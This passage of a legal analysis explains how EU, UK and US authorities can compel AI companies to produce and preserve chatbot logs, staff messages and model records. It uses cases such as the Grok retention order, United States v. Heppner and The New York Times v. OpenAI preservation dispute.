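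Grok on X easily falls under the Regulation because X lets users communicate with each other. A standalone chatbot mostly doesn't, so it has to qualify through data storage, which must be a defining part of the service. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots as covered but says that "defining part" is unclear and needs a case-by-case assessment. Its summary also allows either storage or processing to be the defining part, which matters because every chatbot processes what users type.

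The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023) do not settle whether the regulation covers chatbots. Recital 27 excludes services whose users can communicate "only with the service provider", which seems to describe a chatbot. Read alone, however, that phrase would also exclude ordinary cloud storage, which the same recital includes. The sensible reading is that a service can still qualify through storage even if its users cannot communicate with each other.

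On that reading, the answer depends on the product. ChatGPT keeps past conversations, uploaded files and "memories" that it uses in later answers, and it would be much less useful without them. A court would probably find that storage is a defining component. The case is weak for a chatbot that deletes each conversation when the user closes it, or for a company that keeps logs briefly only to detect abuse, because neither stores conversations on the user's behalf. A company cannot get an official ruling in advance and, as Salgado and colleagues point out, may first learn that an authority considers it covered when an order arrives.

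### One request through both systems

Suppose a man uses ChatGPT to write emails that trick pensioners into transferring their savings, and the police know the email address of his account. If he lives in Ohio and federal agents are investigating, they can first ask OpenAI to preserve the account's data while they gather evidence. Prosecutors then issue a grand jury subpoena for his name, payment details and IP addresses, which could confirm that the account is his.

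To read his conversations, the agents apply to a judge for a warrant. They might show that the card used to pay for the ChatGPT account was also used to pay for the website in the fraudulent emails. They should limit the warrant to the months of the fraud, because OpenAI requires a specific period. They also need a court order forbidding the company to tell the man, since it otherwise notifies users before disclosing their data. OpenAI's staff then copy the conversations and send them by the date set in the warrant.

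Suppose a fraud suspect lives in Lyon, his victims are French, and his account is with OpenAI Ireland. A French prosecutor can order the company to supply his name and payment details within ten days. An investigating judge has to issue or approve an order for his conversations. Fraud carries up to five years in prison in France, which meets the threshold for such an order. The judge need not notify the Irish authority, because the crime and the suspect are both in France. If the suspect lived in Spain, the Irish authority would have ten days to consider objections before OpenAI released the conversations.

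OpenAI Ireland could object that ChatGPT is not a covered service. It could also object that the American company holds the conversations and that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to release them. If the judge kept the order in place despite the second objection, a French court would weigh the two countries' interests. France's interest would be strong, since the suspect, the victims and the crime are all French. If the court upheld the order, OpenAI would have to choose between a European fine and a possible breach of American law. Until that conflict is resolved, a cautious French investigator might also send a request through the US government, though that could take months.

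The French police may have only a fraudulent email, with no account name. An order under the Regulation need not name the user if its sole purpose is to identify that user. The police could therefore ask OpenAI Ireland which account produced the text, and then request a second order for that account's conversations. It is unclear whether the Regulation obliges a company to search everyone's conversations to find the account. The recitals confine orders to specific proceedings about a crime that has already happened, so the police could not ask for everyone who ever requested a persuasive email to a pensioner.

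## Legal limits on what can be compelled

OpenAI Ireland's objections to a French order would depend on the wording of one EU regulation and one American statute. Companies can also rely on general legal principles, which apply to regulators' requests, subpoenas and inspections, but usually narrow a demand rather than defeat it.

### Self-incrimination

In the EU, a company must hand over existing documents even if they prove that it broke the law, but it does not have to admit that it did so. The Court of Justice set this rule in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about a French chemicals company suspected of fixing the price of plastics. The Commission could demand records and ask factual questions, such as who attended a meeting. It could not make Orkem describe the steps it had taken to keep prices up, because the answer would have admitted the infringement that the Commission had to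 prove.

In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke v Commission* (2001), a German steel tube maker argued that human rights law gave it a full right to silence. The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, rejected this because such a right would have hindered the Commission more than was necessary to protect the rights of the defence. But it struck out questions about the purpose of certain meetings and what the participants had decided. Individuals have more protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that authorities may not penalise an individual for withholding answers that could expose them to punitive sanctions.

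Under these rulings, the Commission may ask X how many requests to undress real people Grok fulfilled in January, but probably not why X neglected the risk, because that question assumes the infringement. The rule offers little protection when the infringement is the lack of a document. If the Commission demands X's risk assessment from before Grok's launch and X never wrote one, X has to say so, and that answer nearly proves the breach.

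American companies have even less protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1906 that the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination does not belong to corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the sole shareholder of two small companies argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. He lost five to four. The dissenters thought it a fiction to treat handing over the records as the company's act alone. The majority conceded only that prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had produced the records himself.

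An AI company cannot use the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold documents from a grand jury or the FTC. Executives, including the Anthropic executives from whom the FTC has demanded testimony, can still refuse to answer questions if the answers could expose them to prosecution. In a civil case, a court may hold their silence against them.

### Advice from lawyers

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers from disclosure, but its scope depends on who is investigating. When the European Commission inspected a Manchester office of the chemicals group Akzo Nobel in 2003, it found emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court of Justice ruled in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) that privilege did not cover the emails. It reasoned that a salaried lawyer is less able to resist an employer's wishes than an independent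 lawyer is to resist a client's.

Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands supported Akzo. The argument for their position is that company lawyers answer to the same professional bodies as other lawyers, and that managers will ask fewer awkward questions if officials can read the replies. English and American courts protect company lawyers' advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court also protected what employees tell the company's lawyers, though not the underlying facts.

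If a company's in-house lawyer in San Francisco emails the safety team that a product needs a risk assessment before launch, a California court would normally protect that email from the state's attorney general. The European Commission could probably read it, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo* that legal privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. However, *Akzo* concerned competition law, and the court has yet to apply it to the Digital Services Act or the AI Act. Hiring an American law firm would not help, because EU privilege covers only independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area.

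Handing the email over voluntarily could also allow opponents in US lawsuits to obtain it. The federal appeals court for California held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a company that volunteers privileged documents to the government generally loses the privilege against everyone else. A company in this position has good reason to wait for a binding order, so that it can show it had no choice.

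### Incident reports

American law separately protects "work product", material prepared because of expected litigation. Capital One tried to claim this protection for a report on a 2019 breach in which a hacker took data on about 106 million people. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with such incidents. After the breach, its outside lawyers hired Mandiant to do essentially the same work and report to them. Capital One then shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its auditor.

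In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge ordered Capital One to give its report on a data breach to customers who were suing it, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The courts reasoned that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even if nobody had sued. Capital One later settled, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In an earlier case over a breach at the retailer Target, the court protected the work of a team that advised the lawyers from disclosure because a second team had carried out the ordinary investigation.

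AI laboratories are in much the same position as Capital One. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents, so they would have to write reports even if they expected no lawsuit. OpenAI promised the authorities a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, so it could hardly claim that the report was written only for its lawyers. The company would have a much stronger claim to protection for a separate memo on its legal liability.

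### Chats with an AI service

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare a defence after receiving a grand jury subpoena. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these chats when they searched his home. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could read them in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026).

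The chats were not communications with a lawyer, because Claude is not one. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to authorities. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the research, and sending them the results afterwards did not make the chats privileged. Rakoff called the purpose of the chats a closer question and suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if the lawyers had directed its use.

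A jury convicted Heppner on 7 May (Justice Department, *U.S. v. Heppner*, 2025). On 21 October the court postponed sentencing without setting a new date, and Heppner reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, 2026). Federal defendants normally cannot appeal until they are sentenced, so the ruling could stand unreviewed for some time.

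Other judges have protected similar chats in civil cases. In the New York case *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) cancelled a subpoena for a defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs. The plaintiffs had sought the data from OpenAI (New England Biz Law Update, 2026). The day before, a Texas court had protected a businessman's ChatGPT conversations even though he had lawyers, but ordered him to disclose which case documents he had shared with the chatbot (Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery*, 2026). A federal court in Michigan called AI platforms "tools, not persons", so using one did not amount to disclosing information to an outsider (Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*).

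These rulings conflict less than they appear to. American civil procedure generally protects material that a party prepares for litigation, with or without a lawyer. Rakoff applied the doctrine in a criminal case and read it as protecting lawyers' thinking. An AI company's staff could therefore have more protection for such chats in a lawsuit by an attorney general than in a criminal investigation.

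AI company employees also tend to use their own company's models. Their prompts never leave the company, which weakens the argument that the chats were not confidential, but the objection that a chatbot is not a lawyer still applies. None of these rulings would protect an engineer who asked the company's chatbot to summarise a failed safety test in the ordinary course of work.

### Broad demands and private data

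Companies often call a broad demand a "fishing expedition", meaning a search for wrongdoing that the authority has no specific reason to suspect. Meta tested this defence after the European Commission ordered it in May 2020 to produce documents held by three managers that contained certain phrases. The phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and the Commission warned of a possible fine of €8 million a day (The Irish Times, *Meta loses court battle with European Commission*, 2023). An earlier version of the order had covered 58 people (Alessi, *Overview of the Meta v. Commission Case Before the Court*, 2026).

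Meta argued that the European Commission's search terms were such ordinary words that they were bound to catch irrelevant and private documents. The EU's General Court dismissed its case, T-451/20, in May 2023. The court held that the Commission only had to reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it establish the suspected infringement. The Commission did not have to justify each search term, and the court reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically contested.

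Meta won some protection for private material. Documents unconnected with its business that contained sensitive personal data went into a virtual data room, a secure online space where a few officials could read them with Meta's lawyers present. Officials could then add only the relevant ones to the case file. The court refused to extend this procedure to business documents that also contained sensitive data, and it did not require Meta to get consent from the people concerned or to black out their names.

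Meta appealed. In February 2026 an Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion, recommended dismissing the appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

If the Commission follows that advice, it could search the messages of Grok's engineers for words as common as "filter" or "photo", provided it could connect them to a suspected breach. A data room might also work for conversation logs, with officials reading a sample in the presence of the company's lawyers and copying only the relevant chats. But Meta's data room kept officials away from private documents that were irrelevant to the case, whereas users' intimate conversations with a chatbot may themselves be evidence.

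### Trade secrets

A company cannot withhold system prompts, source code or training methods from an investigator just because they are worth more when competitors do not have them. The US Supreme Court stated in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege. EU law takes the same approach and focuses on what officials may do with the material afterwards. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Commission had shown a company's documents to the competitor that had complained about it. The Court of Justice held that the Commission should first have given the company a chance to object and go to court.

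In the United States, the FTC must keep material it obtains by compulsory process confidential, and a federal official who unlawfully reveals a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year. State public records laws usually contain exceptions for trade secrets, but a company responding to 42 states together has to consider each state's rules, and each state may hold its own copy of the material. The company would normally ask for a written confidentiality agreement before the states share anything.

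Companies can object that penalizing a leak does not undo it, which is a much stronger argument for model weights than for an outdated system prompt. Even for weights, proportionality is the better argument, because the company can offer supervised testing instead of a copy.

### Records held abroad

The leading EU case on foreign records involves Nuctech, a Chinese scanner maker that kept staff mailboxes in China. According to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024), the Commission demanded the mailboxes during an April 2024 inspection of Nuctech's Dutch and Polish subsidiaries. The subsidiaries objected that international law did not allow the demand, that they had no access to the data, and that they could face penalties under Chinese law for releasing it.

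The General Court's president refused to suspend the demand partly because nothing showed that the subsidiaries could not access the data, according to an analysis on an NYU law blog. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismissed an appeal in March 2025. The main case is still pending after a hearing on 14 April 2026 (VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026)). Nuctech is also asking the court to rule that the Commission lacked sufficient grounds for the inspection (Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*).

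According to the same NYU analysis, the ruling will probably affect investigations under the Digital Services Act. If the Commission wins the main case, X's Irish company could not refuse to produce Grok's safety files merely because they were stored on an American server. It would have to show that its staff could not get them, and the Commission could then ask who in the group had decided to block their access.

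The strength of an objection based on foreign law depends on the type of record. No general American law stops a company from sending a European regulator its own staff messages or system prompts. The Stored Communications Act may well forbid it from releasing the content of users' conversations, so an AI company would have a stronger objection to handing those over than Nuctech had for its employees' emails.

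In Britain, whether an authority can demand documents held abroad depends on the wording of the statute it uses. The Supreme Court refused to let the Serious Fraud Office demand an American company's foreign records in the *KBR* case, but the Court of Appeal later allowed the competition authority to demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen. Ofcom is in a stronger position than the Serious Fraud Office was, because the Online Safety Act expressly covers documents outside the UK.

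### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing people for what they say, and a demand for documents can be a form of punishment. In May 2025 the FTC sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog that had published an article critical of Musk and X. According to a federal appeals court order (D.C. Circuit, 2025), the FTC wanted Media Matters' communications about labelling content as hate speech or misinformation, its studies of online advertising, the data and code behind them, and its budgets.

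Media Matters sued before the FTC tried to enforce the demand, and the agency argued that no court could consider the complaint until it sought enforcement. In August 2025 a federal judge disagreed and blocked the demand, finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus", as Media Matters reports. Americans for Prosperity Foundation describes an injunction at that stage as "almost unheard of". In October the appeals court refused to lift the injunction.

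In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters and two others to groups that track misinformation, after settling related claims against advertisers (Bloomberg Government's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026)). Federal judges had also blocked investigations of Media Matters by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

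Days after the FTC's withdrawal, the Supreme Court made it easier to bring such cases early. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed information about the donors of First Choice, an anti-abortion organisation that runs pregnancy centres. The justices held unanimously that the subpoena had already harmed First Choice, because it would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). First Choice could therefore go to federal court without waiting for a state court to order compliance. In 2022, however, the federal appeals court for California had ruled that Twitter's challenge to a Texas demand for content moderation records was premature.

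King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for recipients of subpoenas, but the ruling settles only when they may sue. An AI company's closest equivalent to a donor list is a record of which users asked its chatbot about a sensitive subject, and a demand for their names might deter others from asking. A demand for reports on hacking tests is unlikely to have that effect.

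If Anthropic sued the FTC, it could make some of the same arguments as Media Matters, which relied partly on public statements by Andrew Ferguson and other officials. Ferguson chaired the agency when it sent both demands. Anthropic would also have to show that the FTC would not have acted but for its speech, which the break-ins and the similar demand to OpenAI would make hard to prove. The First Amendment is no defence outside the United States, so the Justice Department's reported refusal to help the Paris prosecutors does not entitle X to ignore a French judge.

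### Challenging a demand

The time to comply often runs out before a court decides whether the demand was lawful. Whether the company must answer in the meantime varies:

| Demand | Where to challenge it | Does a challenge suspend the duty to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission decision under the Digital Services Act | EU General Court, within two months | No, unless the court orders it |
| Ofcom information notice | High Court, by judicial review | No, unless the court orders it |
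| Information Commissioner's notice | A tribunal, normally within 28 days | Yes, except in urgent cases |
| FTC civil investigative demand | The FTC, within 20 days | Yes, for the disputed parts, until the FTC rules |
| Grand jury subpoena | The court supervising the grand jury | No, unless the court orders it |
| Search warrant | A court, usually after the search | No |

To suspend a Commission decision, a company must show that it has a serious case and that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Meta applied in July 2020, and the General Court's president temporarily suspended the demand while considering the application. Alessi notes that Meta still handed over almost a million documents in August. The president rejected the application in October. Without the temporary suspension, refusing for three months could have cost Meta about €720 million, at €8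 million a day.

The court ruled on Meta's main case almost three years after Meta sued. If Meta had won, the Commission could not have used the documents as evidence, but its officials would already have read them.

A company normally cannot challenge a simple request under the Digital Services Act in court, because it is free not to answer. The AI Act is less clear. It does not call a request for information a decision, yet a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. EU courts look at a measure's legal effects rather than its title, so a provider would have a good argument that it can challenge the request immediately instead of waiting for the fine.

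Companies challenge national authorities in national courts. In July 2026 Meta asked a court to halt inquiries by Ireland's media regulator into the recommended feeds on Facebook and Instagram (The Irish Times, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, 2026). In the United States, a company that fails to get a grand jury subpoena cancelled generally cannot appeal until it has disobeyed the subpoena and a judge has held it in contempt. Few companies will risk contempt to protect an ordinary document, but one might for a lawyer's memo or a model's weights.

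## Preserving evidence once an investigation is likely

Investigators usually try to secure records first and argue about access afterwards, because a dispute over access can last longer than a company keeps the records. Meta's challenge to the European Commission's search terms took almost three years to reach a first judgment, while an AI company may delete a conversation log after 30 days. Preserving records does not by itself disclose them, so the law allows it on weaker grounds than production.

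### How records disappear

Under the retention policy in OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company permanently deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. It also removes business customers' prompts and the model's answers from its API logs after 30 days. It never stores the conversations of customers with "zero data retention" agreements, so it has none to preserve.

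Staff messages can disappear quickly. While Epic Games was suing Google over its app store, Google let employees decide which internal chats to keep and deleted the rest after 24 hours. A federal judge found in 2023 that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence. He later told the jury it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic. In January 2024 the FTC and the US Justice Department added language covering such messaging tools to their standard preservation letters.

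AI companies also replace their models every few months and change system prompts and filters more often, and engineers may overwrite the old versions.

In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI had kept the logs of its July tests for 30 days, as it does with API logs, it would have deleted a log from 20 July on 19 August, the day before Alabama served its subpoena. But American law requires a company to stop deleting relevant records once a lawsuit is foreseeable, and the attorneys general's letter of 3 August had made one foreseeable, if the break-in had not already done so.

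### Who can stop the deletion

| Instrument | Trigger | Duration | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission retention order, Digital Services Act | The Commission is monitoring a very large service; it need not suspect a breach | Whatever the order specifies | Fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover |
| UK data preservation notice | A coroner tells Ofcom about a child's death | One year, extendable by up to six months at a time | Deliberate deletion is a crime |
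| US preservation request, 18 USC 2703(f) | A government agency asks | 90 days, renewable once | None in the section itself |
| European Preservation Order | A prosecutor or judge is investigating any crime | 60 days, extendable by 30 | Fine of up to 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Legal hold | The company can reasonably foresee litigation | Until the matter ends | Court sanctions; prison for deliberate obstruction |

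American investigators can send a preservation request without a judge's approval or any stated suspicion. The provider must then keep the records it already holds about an account for 90 days, or 180 if the request is renewed, which gives investigators time to obtain a warrant. The law professor Orin Kerr argues that copying someone's account to preserve it is a seizure, which the Fourth Amendment forbids without good grounds. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected that argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), partly because the user could still use his account.

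Section 2703(f) is part of the Stored Communications Act, so if a court ruled that the Act did not cover chatbots, OpenAI could treat a preservation request as voluntary. It would still risk an obstruction charge if it destroyed the data to hinder the investigation.

Prosecutors can use the European Preservation Order more freely than the European Production Order, which is part of the same regulation. A production order for prompts requires a judge and a fairly serious crime, but a prosecutor can have the same prompts preserved for any crime. A French prosecutor could therefore stop OpenAI Ireland from deleting the prompts a user typed to make a chatbot deny the Holocaust, even though the offence is too minor for a production order. The prosecutor would then have to request the prompts another way, such as through the EU's ordinary procedure for obtaining evidence from another member state.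 Once the prosecutor confirms having made that request, the provider must keep the data for as long as it takes to produce it, even beyond the 90 days.

In Britain, a coroner triggers a data preservation notice by giving Ofcom a dead child's name, date of birth and any known email addresses. The UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement* explains that procurators fiscal, who investigate sudden deaths in Scotland, have the same role. The notices cover content, search requests, friend lists and the channels a child followed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on consultation on data preservation notices*. This list suits social networks better than chatbots. A conversation with a companion chatbot could reveal more than a friend list, but the notices do not cover chatbots outside the Online Safety Act.

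A company may have to impose a legal hold before any authority requests one. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a New York federal judge held that a party must suspend its routine deletion of relevant documents once it reasonably anticipates litigation. One angry email from a user rarely makes a lawsuit foreseeable, but after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not expect one. Most legal systems in continental Europe have no such general duty, so authorities there depend more on explicit orders to preserve evidence.

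### The Grok retention order

The Commission first ordered X to retain documents about its recommendation algorithms in January 2025, amid claims that the algorithms had amplified far-right content during the German election campaign (Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records*). That order ran until the end of 2025. On 8 January 2026 the Commission announced that it had extended the order to all internal documents and data about Grok, until the end of 2026. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, described this as telling a platform to "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them" (GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*).

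The European Commission ordered X to retain all documents relating to Grok and opened a formal investigation 18 days later. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* called the order a preventive measure. The order meant X could not lawfully delete those documents before the investigation began.

The order came too late to protect all the evidence, because users had been creating the sexualised images since late 2025, when the earlier order covered recommendation algorithms but did not clearly cover Grok. Whether X still has its filter settings and staff messages from those weeks depends on how long it normally keeps such records and whether it had imposed a legal hold. It had reason to impose one, because French prosecutors were already investigating it.

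By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a renewal of the order, which expires on 31 December. That is weak evidence that the order will lapse, since the Commission announced the last extension a week after the first order had run out. But automatic deletion could erase messages during even a week's gap. The Grok investigation could easily last into 2028, so the Commission has good reason to renew the order before it expires. If the order lapsed, X would still have to keep the supporting documents for its risk assessments for three years, but this duty does not cover ordinary logs or staff chats.

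The European Commission's retention order to X covers all data related to Grok, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. Read literally, that includes every conversation a European user had with the chatbot. A New York court imposed a similarly broad order on OpenAI in 2025, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence of what happens when a company must preserve all its users' chats.

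### The New York Times case against OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT, and other news publishers filed similar cases. OpenAI argues that training is "fair use", which American copyright law permits, and the court had not ruled on this by 2 November 2026 (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers wanted conversation logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users. These are private lawsuits, but a company has the same duty to preserve evidence when it expects a government agency to sue it in federal court.

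In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. Four months later it still had not said whether it would do either without a court order. In *Order*, issued on 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

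In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order forced it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. In its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), the company added that the publishers had no evidence to justify such a sweeping order. Wang replied at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). She also confirmed that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

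District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). The inference is weak, since people also delete chats about their health, their marriages and their employers, but nobody could test it without keeping some of the deleted chats. A random sample would have been enough and would have affected far fewer people.

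OpenAI stored the retained chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under terms the parties agreed in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also preserve future logs from accounts connected with about 90 websites that the publishers named, wherever the users are.

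### Twenty million conversations

The publishers then asked for conversations to examine. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the *Times* had initially demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, and Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

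A sample of 20 million conversations is enough to estimate how often something fairly common happens. If ChatGPT reproduced an article once in every 100,000 conversations, the sample would contain about 200 examples, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of roughly 14%. A sample of 120 million would contain about 1,200 examples, with a margin of roughly 6%. For something that happens once in ten million conversations, the smaller sample would contain only about two examples. A regulator therefore needs to decide what it is looking for before agreeing to a sample size.

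OpenAI had removed identifying details from the conversations, and in December 2025 it delivered them with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. In March she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

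In a July motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). By their account, it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations because it had deleted the originals. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. Replacing that many conversations can distort a sample if the missing ones differ from the replacements. The publishers argue that they did differ, leaving too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

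### Deletion duties against preservation duties

The GDPR lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it and gives people a right to have their data erased, but both rules allow companies to keep evidence. A company can refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims or that EU or national law requires it to keep. X can rely on the exception for legal obligations when it follows the Commission's retention order, but only for data the order covers.

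OpenAI was in a harder position with its European users, because a New York court's order does not create an obligation under EU law. It could have invoked the exception for legal claims, but that exception covers only data necessary for the claim, and few European users' deleted chats could have been relevant to a newspaper's copyright. The parties removed those users from the arrangement before any European authority had to decide the issue.

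A targeted hold reduces the conflict most, because the company can keep deleting everything else. Lawyers can define the hold by account, date or subject, as the parties did with the 90 websites, but it works only if the company can find the relevant records. In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it could not preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. The News Plaintiffs allege that it already had tools for such searches and a searchable collection of 78 million conversations without users' identities. If they are right, a narrower order was possible from the start, and OpenAI's denial helped bring about the broad order it objected to.

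If a company can't narrow the hold, it can segregate the data. The GDPR calls this "restriction", which means the company stores the data but generally may not use it except for legal claims. Segregation prevents staff from training models on chats that users wanted to delete, but it does not protect those users from other investigations. Police with a valid warrant could presumably obtain a deleted chat that OpenAI had kept for the *Times* case.

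A pseudonymised copy replaces names and account numbers with codes, and the company stores the key separately. For many regulatory questions it is as useful as the original. Ofcom could use the coded accounts to find out whether 1,000 requests to undress people in photographs came from 1,000 users or from ten, which it could not do with logs that had no account information. If one request led to a prosecution, the key would connect it to a person. The copy is still personal data under the GDPR, and users often type their own names or other people's, so the company has to clean the text too. OpenAI's 19 billion redactions show the risk of removing so much that nobody can read the evidence.

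These methods do not determine how long a hold should last. An investigation can continue for years, and lawyers have little incentive to release records that somebody might later accuse them of destroying. A company can better justify a long hold to a data protection authority if it reviews the hold at fixed dates and asks investigators which records they no longer need.

### Penalties for losing or destroying evidence

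In American federal lawsuits, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept a record for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as barring the party from using related evidence. The judge may tell jurors to assume that the record was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only with proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court for New York confirmed that negligence is not enough to justify telling jurors this.

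The News Plaintiffs want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their articles. They also want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. Their case is weaker on the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI compressed. They say this made the logs unsearchable, but OpenAI's own engineer said the company could retrieve and decompress such logs, at a cost. Deleting logs, especially after the May 2025 order, is more serious. A judge can punish the breach of an order under a separate part of Rule 37, without the proof of intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its harshest sanctions.

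OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)). It can also argue that its deletions before the order followed a published privacy policy, which is evidence that it was not trying to hide anything. Wang had not announced a decision by early December.

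A company's reasons for deleting something can also become evidence. Authors suing OpenAI asked why it had deleted data taken from pirated books. In November 2025 Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up legal privilege over its internal discussions of the deletion, because it could not deny infringing copyright wilfully while withholding evidence that might show it had (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books not privileged, US judge rules*).

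Knowingly destroying, altering or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime under 18 USC 1519, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started, because the section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one. Congress passed it in 2002 after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. Before the shredding, Andersen's managers and a company lawyer had reminded staff to follow its document retention policy. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction, which was under an older law, because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

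An AI company that forgets to suspend its usual 30-day deletion schedule therefore commits no crime under section 1519, though it may face civil sanctions. A manager who hears that the FTC is preparing a demand and urges staff to catch up on their deletions runs a much greater risk of prosecution. In France, anyone who destroys a document that could help uncover a crime, in order to obstruct the discovery of the truth, faces up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. X's managers face that risk as long as the Paris investigation continues, whether or not the Commission renews its order.

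## Designing records that can withstand an investigation

A legal hold can preserve only records that a company has already made. If a company never recorded which system prompt was in use on the day of an incident, a retention order cannot recover that information. The law requires AI companies to keep some records before any investigation begins, but it lets them decide whether to keep most of what an investigator would need.

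### What companies must already keep

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, and do not apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help the provider and its customers monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data other high-risk systems must record.

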